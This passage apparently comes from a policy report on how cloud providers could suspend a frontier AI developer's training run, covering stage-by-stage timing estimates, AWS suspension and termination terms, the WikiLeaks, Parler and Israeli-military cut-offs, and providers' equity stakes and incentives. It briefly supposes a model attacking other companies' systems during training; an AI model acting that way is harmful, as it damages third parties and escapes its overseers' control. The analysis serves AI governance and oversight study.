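The durations below are assumptions. In the fast case, the provider has agreed on a procedure in advance, the order is clear, no notice period applies, and the provider suspends the developer's whole account on a shared cloud. In the slow case, lawyers dispute whether the order is valid, and the provider has to find one run among many on several bare-metal clusters and isolate it without disturbing the developer's other work.

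| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | 60 minutes | 72 hours |
| Identification | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Execution | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| Confirmation | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total | 80 minutes | 102 hours |

The five minutes for execution are consistent with Railway's experience and with the two minutes that Amazon's SageMaker gives a job to finish. The figures for legal review are much less certain. The nearest comparison is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, when users lost access less than five hours after the government's order arrived. But Anthropic was switching off its own product and did not have to find a customer's job first.

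Legal review takes up 75% of the fast case and 71% of the slow one, so faster execution would save little time. Even if execution were instantaneous, the slow case would still last 98 hours. Preparation would help far more. If the provider searched for the run during legal review, the total would fall to 78 hours. If it had instead settled the legal questions beforehand and needed only an hour for review, the total would be 31 hours, and identification would become the longest stage. The provider could also shorten identification by suspending the whole account. If that reduced it to an hour, the run would stop after eight hours, but so would everything else the developer had on that cloud.

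How much the delay matters depends on the reason for the suspension. 102 hours is a little under 5% of a 90-day training run, so a regulator worried about what the finished model might do would usually still be in time. If the model were attacking other companies' systems during training, even the 80 minutes of the fast case could be too long.

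## Suspension rights in cloud contracts

A provider needs a contractual right to suspend a developer without a government order. Checking for that right would be a large part of the legal review, which is the longest stage in both the fast and slow cases above.

Most cloud customers click to accept a standard agreement that they cannot change, while large customers can negotiate an enterprise agreement. A frontier developer almost certainly has a negotiated agreement, but the standard one is public and shows how much freedom a provider keeps when the customer cannot negotiate. AWS's standard agreement is a good example because several versions of it are available.

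### What AWS's standard terms allow

Under its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend a customer's use of some or all of its services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that any of these conditions holds:

- The customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to any third party, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or any third party to legal liability, or could be fraudulent.
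- The customer is in material breach of the agreement.
- The customer has not met its payment obligations.
- The customer is insolvent or has stopped operating normally.

The first two conditions also cover the customer's own users. If a developer served its model from AWS, AWS could in principle suspend the developer over what one of its users did with the model.

AWS can suspend a developer as soon as it gives notice, without first offering a chance to fix the problem. Google Cloud normally offers that chance except in an emergency. ConductAtlas' *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026), a page from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, counts provisions like AWS's on 269 of 343 platforms, though many of these are not cloud providers.

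A developer may have to pay for chips it cannot use while AWS has suspended its account. It owes whatever AWS charges for the suspension period and gets no service credits, which are the partial refunds AWS gives for outages. AWS may choose not to bill for time after the suspension begins, but it keeps the right to charge for that time if it reinstates the account.

A suspension can also quickly become a termination. If the developer has not fixed the problem within 30 days, AWS may end the contract immediately, and it need not wait 30 days if the problem cannot be fixed. AWS keeps the customer's data for another 30 days when it ends a contract without giving a reason, but it does not promise to do so when it terminates over an unresolved suspension. A developer whose only checkpoints were at AWS could lose them about a month after the suspension began, whereas Google waits nine months before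 marking a suspended project for deletion.

### When AWS narrowed its own power

AWS narrowed its suspension clause before 2026, although two documents from that year suggest that it did so over the summer. ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension Rights*, a record from May 2026, quotes AWS as being able to suspend "if we determine" that a ground exists, including any breach of the agreement. In the version of the agreement dated August 14, 2026, AWS must "reasonably determine" this, and a breach must be "material".

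The May record seems to be a misquotation. ConductAtlas also published a comparison of the versions dated March 13 and May 18, 2026, and both contain the stricter wording. So does AWS's *UK G-Cloud 14 Framework Agreement* (2024), the terms on which AWS sells to British public bodies. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the August revision changed only how AWS determines a customer's country and the layout of a table.

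The real change came between May 2022 and May 2024. The version AWS (2022) issued on May 6, 2022 still contained "if we determine" and covered any breach, as did a 2017 copy filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026) lists general rewrites in January and October 2023. Either could have introduced the new wording, but AWS described both as making the agreement easier to read and announced no change to the grounds for suspension. Its October notice mentions suspended accounts only to clarify when AWS issues their invoices.

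| Term | AWS, May 2022 | AWS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for suspending | AWS "determines" that a ground exists | AWS "reasonably determines" it |
| Breach required | Any | Material |
| Notice | Can be simultaneous | Can be simultaneous |
| Chance to fix the problem first | None | None |
| Scope | Any or all services | Any or all services |
| Fees during suspension | Customer owes them | Customer owes what AWS bills |
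| Immediate termination | Whenever AWS may suspend | Only if the problem cannot be fixed, or persists for 30 days |
| Termination at a government's request | Immediate | Immediate |
| Promise to keep data after an immediate termination | None | None |
| Compensation for suspension | Excluded by name | Excluded as "unavailability" |

The new wording would matter if a developer contested its suspension. Under the 2022 terms, AWS had to show little beyond the fact that it had made a determination. US contract law generally implies a duty of good faith, so AWS could not have invented a reason, but a suspension based on an honest mistake would probably have been allowed. Under the current terms, the developer can argue that no reasonable provider would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. AWS would need records of what it knew and why it could not wait.

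Such records might be hard to produce in the cases that worry regulators most. AWS promises not to access a customer's content except to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding order, so it would probably know little about what a training run was producing. If AWS acted on secret intelligence from a government agency, it might not be able to show an arbitrator or a court the basis for its decision.

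The standard is still fairly low. To suspend on the liability ground, AWS needs a reasonable basis for thinking that the customer's use could lead to liability, which is much easier than showing that it probably will. The material-breach requirement may protect developers more, because AWS can no longer halt a training run over a minor breach of its rules.

The change to termination is at least as important. In 2022, AWS could end the contract immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend. Now it usually has to suspend first and wait 30 days, during which the developer can fix the problem or dispute the decision.

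### Whether a dangerous training run is a ground for suspension

Suppose AWS wants to stop a developer from training a model that outside experts believe could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The developer has broken no law and pays its bills, and the training run does not interfere with any other tenant.

AWS could argue that the run poses a security risk to third parties. The developer would reply that the clause is about the security of computer systems, and that a model still in training cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The clause does not define "security risk", so either reading is possible. AWS's argument would be much stronger if the model had started attacking outside computers during training, because the use of AWS's machines would then be causing the harm.

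The liability ground is broader, because it covers liability for AWS or for "any third party". But AWS would have to identify a legal claim that somebody could plausibly bring. This is difficult if no law restricts the training and no court has held a developer or cloud provider responsible for something similar. If a legislature made companies liable for harm from dangerous models, AWS would gain a stronger right to suspend without changing its terms.

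The remaining ground is material breach. Customers must follow AWS's acceptable use policy, which AWS may change at any time by posting a new version on its website. AWS could therefore forbid certain kinds of training and enforce the ban against customers who kept using its services. Heim and colleagues encouraged providers to add such conditions. A ban introduced to stop one customer's training run would be easier to challenge as bad faith than one already in place when the run began.

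AWS's Service Terms, which override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict, might help either side. In the August 2025 edition, since updated, AWS (2025) required customers who used its AI services to follow its Responsible AI Policy. A developer running its own software on rented machines could argue that it was not using an AI service. Customers also had to provide information that AWS reasonably requested to check their compliance. Under this rule, AWS could have asked a developer about a suspicious run and treated a refusal to answer as a breach.

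The same edition gave customers two business days after notice to remove content that AWS reasonably believed was illegal or violated a material term. If model weights count as content, a developer could have claimed those two days before AWS acted. AWS could act without notice if the content was illegal or threatened its services, or if a government ordered or requested the removal.

If AWS had no ground for suspension, it could still end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. That is about seven times the 102 hours of the slow case and a third of a 90-day training run. The developer could use the time to finish the run or move its checkpoints to another provider. AWS could therefore use this right to drop a developer it distrusted, but not to respond to an emergency.

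AWS may also terminate a developer's contract immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". A request is enough, so the government would not need the power to order the termination. By contrast, AWS may disclose a customer's content to a government only to meet a legal duty or comply with a binding order.

Government requests are not among the grounds for suspension. If an official asked AWS to pause a developer's account for a week, AWS would have a clearer right to terminate the contract than to pause the account. It could argue that the right to terminate includes the right to take milder action, or that ignoring the request could expose it to liability. The omission may matter little in practice, because a developer would probably rather accept a pause than lose its contract and data. A provider could also avoid the argument by adding government requests to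 its suspension clause.

### What a wrongful suspension would cost the provider

AWS's standard terms limit what a developer could recover for a wrongful suspension. AWS and the customer each give up claims against the other for lost profits, revenue, customers and opportunities, and for the unavailability of the services. The terms also cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services involved.

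For a large developer, the excluded losses would matter much more than the cap. Suppose a developer pays AWS $3 billion a year for a training cluster, and a wrongful ten-day suspension delays a new model, costing the developer $500 million in sales. That loss is well below the $3 billion cap, but the contract excludes lost revenue and claims for the ten days of unavailability, so the developer might recover almost nothing.

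The limits do not apply where the law forbids them, and many legal systems do not let a company exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing. A developer that believed AWS had acted in bad faith to help its own AI business would probably argue that the limits do not apply for this reason. Even then, AWS might claim statutory immunity.

The developer would probably care more about getting its machines back than about damages. It could ask for an order restoring its access, but the order would have to come quickly, because AWS might rent the chips to someone else in the meantime, and the developer would then get its account back without the cluster.

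AWS therefore risks little in damages under its standard terms if it suspends a large customer. Losing that customer's future business, which is worth much more to AWS, would be a far stronger deterrent.

### Why large developers negotiate

Standard terms suit neither side of a deal for a frontier cluster. A developer cannot plan a year of training around a provider that may end the contract with 30 days' notice, or change it by posting a new version online. The provider has a similar problem because the customer may close its account at any time. Amazon is unlikely to have built a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle on those terms.

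Larger customers have more bargaining power. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, explained in 2021 that enterprise agreements usually start from more generous terms, and that customers can then negotiate more time to fix a breach, more time to pay and more notice of changes. Providers do not negotiate the acceptable use policy itself, but they may agree in writing on how it applies to a customer. Leong gives the example of a security company that breaks into other businesses' systems at their request and might want the provider to confirm that this is not forbidden hacking.

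An AI developer could ask for similar protection. For example, the developer may have to let a model attempt cyberattacks to find out whether it can help with them, and would not want the provider's abuse team to shut down the test. The provider could use the same negotiation to obtain a right to suspend dangerous training runs. That would settle the argument over what "security risk" means before an emergency.

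Negotiation does not always change the suspension clause. The British public sector buys from AWS under a national framework agreement that overrides AWS's own terms where they conflict. Yet the terms AWS submitted for the framework in 2024 contain the same grounds for suspension as its online agreement, and the same right to suspend immediately. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, which spend far more than a typical public body and have more to lose from a suspension.

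The SEC's public files contain some contracts of this kind, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose important agreements. They include CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers bare-metal machines, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. Both have marked gaps where CoreWeave left out information that it treats as confidential and considers "not material". Under securities law, whether information is material depends on its importance to investors. A detail that hardly affects CoreWeave's value, such as how many hours' notice it must give before cutting off a cluster, could still matter a great deal to a regulator.

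The parties would negotiate these details because the sums involved are large. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at up to about $22.4 billion, after adding an agreement worth up to $6.5 billion for training OpenAI's next models. If OpenAI spent the full amount evenly over five years (assumed here for scale), it would pay about $12 million a day. A ten-day suspension would put about $120 million in fees in dispute, not counting the cost of the delayed models.

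Three kinds of clause determine who bears that cost. A take-or-pay clause obliges the customer to pay for reserved computing even if it goes unused, as Anthropic must under its commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Unless the clause made an exception for suspensions, the developer would keep paying while its machines were off. If it did, the provider would lose the income but still have to pay for the chips and the building. The provider would then be reluctant to suspend anyone voluntarily, and would want government-ordered suspensions excluded from the exception.

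Termination clauses determine whether a developer can cancel its contract after a long suspension. If the developer could cancel a multibillion-dollar contract after, say, 30 days without service, the provider would risk losing far more than the month's fees. A neocloud with only a few large customers might not survive the loss, while Amazon or Microsoft could absorb it more easily.

Remedy clauses set out what the provider owes for a wrongful suspension. A developer with enough bargaining power might obtain compensation for lost training time, which AWS's standard terms exclude, or a promise to reserve its cluster until the dispute ends. The promise would probably be more valuable, because finding a new cluster can take a long time. It would also make the developer less likely to fight a suspension it thought was mistaken but expected to be short.

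Negotiated terms do not remove the developer's risk, as Anthropic's warning to investors about its suppliers shows.

### How providers have used these rights

A contract shows what a provider may do but not what it usually does. Leong gives the best general account of how providers act in practice, written the year AWS cut off the social network Parler. She had run an abuse department at an internet provider and spent 20 years reviewing hosting and cloud contracts. Her account is now five years old, and it is hard to check because providers rarely publicize their enforcement.

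Leong found that providers treated customers on the two kinds of contract very differently. Providers knew little about customers who had only clicked to accept, and some assumed they were fraudulent until proven otherwise. They might suspend these customers at once, often automatically and with little explanation. Customers on standard terms who spent heavily usually got more leeway.

When a customer with an enterprise agreement broke the rules, providers generally assumed it was an accident. An employee might have sent spam, for example, or a hacker might have taken over one of the customer's machines. Providers would explain the problem and help solve it, and they often exempted these customers from automatic enforcement.

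Google automatically suspended Railway by mistake even though Railway had its own account manager, which suggests that this protection has limits. A frontier developer on dedicated machines is probably safer from this kind of error, because its provider would notice an automated attempt to switch off an entire campus.

Leong's account also suggests that a provider would be slow to deliberately suspend a frontier developer. Because it wants to keep the revenue, it would call the developer, explain its concern and wait for a response. This approach works well for spam, which the customer usually wants to stop too, but a developer that believed its training run was safe would have reason to prolong the conversation while the run continued. Leong found that providers gave large customers time and help but still insisted that they deal with the problem, and a customer permanently unwilling to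 follow a provider's policies would have to find another provider.

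## Cases in which providers cut off customers by choice

Providers have occasionally cut off well-known customers without being legally required to. AWS dropped WikiLeaks in December 2010 and Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025. In these cases the provider relied on its own terms of service. Microsoft's suspension of the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in 2025, by contrast, followed European sanctions.

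### WikiLeaks, December 2010

In late November 2010, while releasing secret US diplomatic cables, WikiLeaks moved to AWS after attackers flooded its main host with traffic and knocked the site offline. On Tuesday, November 30, staff working for Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. WikiLeaks announced on Wednesday that Amazon had "ousted" it, and Amazon gave its reasons on Thursday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy* (2010). The Columbia Journalism Review dates the cut-off to Tuesday, so AWS seems to have acted within about a day of the inquiry.

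Amazon denied that the inquiry or the attacks had led to its decision. In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), it said WikiLeaks had violated several parts of AWS's terms, which required customers to own or control the rights to their content and promise that it would not injure anyone. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks had no rights to the cables and was endangering innocent people. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010), and Lieberman claimed credit for the decision.

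The timing makes Amazon's denial hard to believe, but it could be true. AWS had hosted the site for only a few days and did not screen customers in advance, so it may have looked at the site only because Senate staff called, and then found a real reason to object.

It is unclear whether AWS gave WikiLeaks any notice, or how long the site was down.

### Parler, January 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had used AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. It moderated content mainly by removing posts after someone reported them. Around the time supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Parler built up a backlog of 26,000 posts that it admitted "potentially encouraged violence".

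On Saturday, January 9, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend Parler's entire account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday. AWS wrote that Parler could not effectively comply with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler received the email at 5:19 p.m., according to its *Complaint* (2021) in a later lawsuit, which gave it just under 31 hours. AWS suspended the account on Sunday night, and Parler went offline.

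The two companies disagree about whether AWS had warned Parler earlier. AWS told the court that it had repeatedly raised concerns in the preceding weeks, and it called the suspension a "last resort", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Parler alleges that AWS forwarded a general complaint on January 6, described the matter as "resolved" the next day, and had never before objected to how Parler moderated posts.

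Parler put up a single static page after about a week and relaunched its service on February 15, 35 days after the suspension. The delay may have been partly technical, because Parler had written its software for AWS's technology and expected a move to take extensive work. But it also had trouble finding a willing host. Parler said it had tried six other providers (Rosenblatt, 2021). Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores, and the companies that supplied its database and login systems also dropped it. A small cloud company in Los Angeles eventually took it on.

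### Parler's lawsuits

Parler sued AWS in federal court in Seattle on January 11 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would restore its service until the court decided the case. Judge Barbara Rothstein held a hearing on January 14 and refused the request on January 21. To get the injunction, Parler had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of equities favored Parler, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. A company with a weaker case can still obtain an injunction if it raises serious questions and would suffer much more than its opponent.

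Rothstein found that Parler was unlikely to win any of its three claims. The first was that AWS had conspired with Twitter to destroy a competitor, in breach of antitrust law. Parler had no evidence of an agreement, and an AWS executive swore that, to their knowledge, the two companies had never discussed Parler. Parler also complained that AWS had not suspended Twitter despite similar posts there. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed, so it could not have suspended the feed.

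Parler's second claim was that AWS had breached their contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem. The contract contained a 30-day period, but the next provision let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and any breach by Parler gave it that right. Parler did not deny that it was in breach. AWS maintained that it had suspended the account rather than terminated the contract, but Rothstein found that this made no difference because AWS could do either in the same circumstances.

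The third claim, that AWS had wrongfully interfered with Parler's business, depended on whether AWS had acted for an improper purpose or by improper means. Parler had offered little more than speculation that it had, and using a contractual right in good faith is not improper.

Rothstein made no finding on whether Parler would suffer irreparable harm. She accepted that the threat of going out of business could qualify, but noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of the damage. She rejected the idea that the public interest favored making AWS host violent posts. Parler did not make a free-speech claim, and Rothstein noted that the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies like AWS.

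Parler's contract contained AWS's older, broader wording. Parler would probably still have lost under the current terms, because Rothstein thought the evidence so far pointed to a material breach. But those terms would have given AWS a weaker argument for terminating the contract immediately.

The ruling did not dismiss Parler's claims, and a February order in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021) gave the company until March 2 to amend its complaint. Parler instead filed *Plaintiff's Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Without Prejudice* that day, which ended the case but left the company free to sue again. It had already filed a new lawsuit against AWS and its parent company in a Washington state court. The new complaint dropped the antitrust claim and made 15 claims under state and local law, including breach of contract. This time Parler wanted money rather than its hosting back, according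 to MyNorthwest (2021). It had already relaunched, which weakened its earlier claim that Amazon had destroyed its business, as Government Technology's *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon* points out.

Amazon accused Parler of seeking a friendlier court and moved the new case to federal court on March 3, minutes before Parler formally served it with the complaint. The move was valid only if the two companies were citizens of different states. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc et al* (2021), Rothstein found that both were citizens of Delaware, Parler because of a trust among its indirect owners. She sent the case back to the state court in September, and its outcome there is unclear. Neither federal case reached a final decision on whether AWS had broken the contract.

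### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations with help from technical consultants.

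On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. He said Microsoft would continue its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. Microsoft had told the ministry of its decision, but Smith did not say how far in advance.

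Microsoft's review examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's data. It found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft may have acted too late to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the original story, according to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Microsoft may therefore have disabled storage that the unit had already emptied, and AWS may have taken over the hosting.

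### How long each suspension took

| | WikiLeaks | Parler | Israeli military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger to cut-off | About a day after the Senate inquiry | Under 5 days after the Capitol attack | Up to 50 days after the Guardian's report |
| Decision to cut-off | A few days at most | At least 31 hours | 41 days at most |
| Notice | Unknown | 31 hours | Unknown |
| Services cut | Website hosting | All | Some storage and AI services |
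| Time offline | Unknown | 35 days | Unknown, with data apparently moved beforehand |

The times from decision to cut-off are only estimates of the minimum or maximum, because neither company has said exactly when it decided. The AWS time is a minimum, since AWS must have decided to suspend Parler by the time it sent the email. The Microsoft time is a maximum if, as seems likely, the company decided after announcing its review.

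### Whether providers would treat AI developers the same way

These cases suggest that the technical step of cutting off a customer is quick. AWS cut off Parler overnight, about when it had said it would, and most of the delay in Microsoft's case came from establishing what the customer was doing. Stopping a frontier training run on bare metal would take more work than stopping a social network.

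Advance notice is more dangerous when the customer is an AI developer. In the 31 hours of notice that Parler had, a developer with a 100-gigabit connection could copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint almost 100 times. A provider that wanted the run to stay stopped would have to give notice at the moment of suspension, as AWS's standard terms allow.

An AI developer could not count on a court to restore its service quickly. Parler waited ten days for a ruling, so it would have been offline for that long even if it had won. Ten days is 11% of a 90-day training run.

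However, a developer might have a stronger case than Parler did. It could deny breaking the rules, and a negotiated contract might give it time to fix a breach. It could also argue that damages would not compensate it, since AWS's standard terms exclude lost revenue. AWS would reply that the developer had agreed to those terms.

The evidence against a training run would also be harder to judge. Rothstein could read violent posts that Parler did not defend, but a case against a training run may rest on a disputed prediction about what the model will be able to do. Even so, a judge might hesitate to make a provider keep running something the provider considers a threat to public safety.

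A provider might not find out about a dangerous run. WikiLeaks published the cables openly and anyone with an account could read Parler's posts, while Microsoft relied on journalists who had sources it lacked. A training run has no public output, so the provider would probably need a whistleblower, a government warning or the developer's own admission. If it then took 50 days to act, as Microsoft did, more than half of a 90-day run would be over.

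The cases are much weaker evidence of whether a provider would be willing to suspend a frontier developer. WikiLeaks had been an AWS customer for only days, and Parler was a startup, while AWS took in tens of billions of dollars a year. The Israeli defense ministry was a more important customer, and its provider conducted a formal review and cut off only some of its services. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but these fit Leong's observation that providers are more patient with large customers. Suspending OpenAI would be a significant loss for CoreWeave, as suspending Anthropic would be for Amazon, although a shortage of AI chips would help them find other customers.

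Parler's 35 days offline are also a poor guide to how long a developer would be without computing. Parler needed only ordinary servers, and its main obstacle was that other companies refused to serve it. A large AI developer might resume the run at another of its providers. If none had enough suitable chips free, or if they all refused, it could wait longer than Parler did.

Suspending a training run would also do a different kind of harm from taking a social network offline. Parler lost users to other platforms while its service was down, and said in March 2021 that it had still not recovered. A developer whose training run was suspended would keep its checkpoints and lose mainly time, as long as its public services stayed up. A provider might therefore be more willing to pause a run as a precaution than to cut off the developer's users. But if the provider had to suspend the whole account,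 the developer would lose users as well as time.

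## Providers' investments in the developers they would suspend

Several of the companies that could suspend OpenAI or Anthropic also own part of them. Amazon holds about a seventh of Anthropic's shares, so suspending Anthropic would put that investment at risk as well as the fees Anthropic pays. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models to its own customers and develops models that compete with them. These interests affect whether a provider would use its contractual right to suspend.

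### Stakes and computing commitments

Anthropic's ownership is the better documented of the two because the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its preliminary filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final percentages may differ slightly because Anthropic sold more shares than the projection assumed, at a higher price. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that valuation, Amazon's stake would be worth up to $257 billion and Google's up to $240 billion. The true values are probably somewhat lower because the valuation seems to include employees' stock options.

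Most of this is profit. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* splits the same $33 billion into at least $13 billion invested and up to $20 billion to come.

Microsoft and Nvidia own smaller stakes in Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Both bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's Nasdaq listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

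These stakes give the providers little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. A company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore cannot vote to stop a training run. Their power over Anthropic comes from supplying its computing and much of its money.

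OpenAI is private, so the figures for its investors come mostly from company announcements and may be out of date. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, but OpenAI has since sold new shares, which will have reduced that percentage. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, less than the $100 billion the two companies had discussed in a September 2025 letter of intent.

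| Investor or supplier | Developer | Stake | Developer's computing commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion on top of earlier contracts |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion, and up to $35 billion more | $138 billion |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| Oracle | OpenAI | None announced | Over $300 billion in five years |
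| Amazon | Anthropic | About 14.7% | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | About 13.7% | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, plus shares bought in 2026 | $44.9 billion, to 2033 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, plus shares bought in 2026 | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |

Nvidia has a large financial interest in both developers, but it mainly sells chips and usually could not switch them off once a cloud company had installed them. Oracle, by contrast, directly controls OpenAI's machines at Abilene but has no announced stake in the company.

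### Four interests

A provider that owns shares in a developer usually has a reason not to suspend it. Amazon's contract with Anthropic is worth an average of $11 billion a year. If Anthropic's share price fell by a little over 4%, Amazon would lose about as much on its stake as the contract is worth in a year, and it would have to explain the loss to its shareholders. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's pre-tax profit for the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion in gains on Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's value would likewise reduce Amazon's profit.

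A provider's stake in a developer can also favor suspension. If a dangerous model would ruin the developer, its shareholders, including the provider, are better off with a delay. But this incentive reflects only the harm that would fall on the developer, not the damage the model might do to others, such as hospitals or power companies.

Revenue from computing also gives providers a reason not to suspend a developer, and some depend on it heavily. Oracle's contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in the year to May 2025. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future business contracted by its commercial customers. Anthropic's highest monthly fee is to SpaceX, which it is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing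 warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than three times the average rate of the Amazon contract. Even if a take-or-pay clause protected these fees during a suspension, the provider could lose the next contract.

The resale revenue a provider would lose depends on how much it suspends. Businesses can buy Anthropic's models through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports. If a provider stopped only a training run, it could keep selling the existing models. It would lose some of these fees and upset its own customers if it also withdrew a model.

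Competition, however, gives providers a reason to suspend a developer they have invested in. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models, so a delay to Anthropic's next model could help them win customers. Google probably has the most to gain because its Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's best. A provider could suspend a developer for this reason and present the suspension as a safety measure.

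Two things limit this temptation. A developer suspended by a rival could sue under antitrust law, and it would have better evidence of motive than Parler had when it sued AWS. A provider that trains frontier models might also hesitate to set a precedent that a regulator could apply to the provider's own training runs.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider owns 15% of a developer worth $1 trillion. It has learned that a training run may be dangerous and is deciding whether to suspend it for 30 days. If it considers only its own finances, it should suspend when:

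p × D > R + E + X

p is the probability that the run causes a serious incident that the suspension would prevent, and D is what the incident would cost the provider. R is the revenue the provider would lose by suspending, E is the fall in the value of its stake, and X is its expected legal cost. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Term | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| R: lost computing and resale revenue | $0.7 billion |
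| E: a 2% fall in a $150 billion stake | $3.0 billion |
| X: expected cost of the developer's claims | $0.3 billion |
| Total cost of suspending | $4.0 billion |
| D: a 20% fall in the stake ($30 billion), plus liability and lost business ($20 billion) | $50 billion |

If p is 2%, the provider expects to lose $1 billion by letting the run continue and $4 billion by suspending it. The provider would suspend the run only if it thought p was above 8%.

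Without the stake, suspending would cost $1 billion and the incident would cost $20 billion, so the threshold for suspending would be 5%. The stake raises the threshold in this example because suspending is certain to lower the share price by 2%, while continuing service carries only a probability p of a 20% fall. If the provider considered only its stake, it would benefit from suspending only if p were above 10%.

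The provider might also earn an extra $1 billion from its own models while its rival was delayed. In that case, its threshold with the stake would fall from 8% to 6%. Without the stake, suspending would cost it nothing overall, so it would gain from suspending the run at even the slightest risk. Equity and competition therefore partly offset each other, but a regulator could not rely on them to balance. A provider would tend to act too late if it had a large stake and weak models of its own, and too readily if it had strong models and no stake.

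Neither threshold includes harm to the public. Suppose the incident would cost everyone else $2 trillion. At a probability of 2%, the expected harm would be $40 billion, about twice the $20 billion that the developer's shareholders together would lose from the suspension. Suspending would then be worthwhile for society, but the provider would still be worse off.

These numbers are easy to dispute, especially p. A provider that wanted to avoid suspending a developer could find an expert who put the probability at 1% instead of 10%, and nobody could prove the expert wrong in time.

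### How a binding order changes the result

An enforceable government order makes it more expensive for the provider to let the run continue. Suppose the provider expects that refusing would cost it $5 billion in penalties and lost government business, and that the order protects it from the developer's claims. Continuing would now cost $6 billion and suspending would cost $3.7 billion, so the provider would comply even though its view of the danger had not changed.

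In this example, the provider does better to comply only if the expected penalty for refusing exceeds $2.7 billion. If it expected to pay only $1 billion, continuing service would cost $2 billion, and it would do better to refuse or to challenge the order in court. A fine that would deter an ordinary company might not deter one with $150 billion invested in the developer.

The government can also make refusal pointless if it has another way to stop the run quickly, such as cutting the site's power. The provider would then lose the revenue and the equity value whether or not it complied, and refusing would add the penalty. Suspending under an order would also damage the provider's relationship with the developer less than suspending voluntarily, so the developer would have less reason to retaliate by moving to a competitor.

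### Amazon's reported warning about Anthropic

A provider that thinks a model is dangerous but does not want to suspend its customer can tell the government instead. Amazon may have done this in June 2026, shortly before the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

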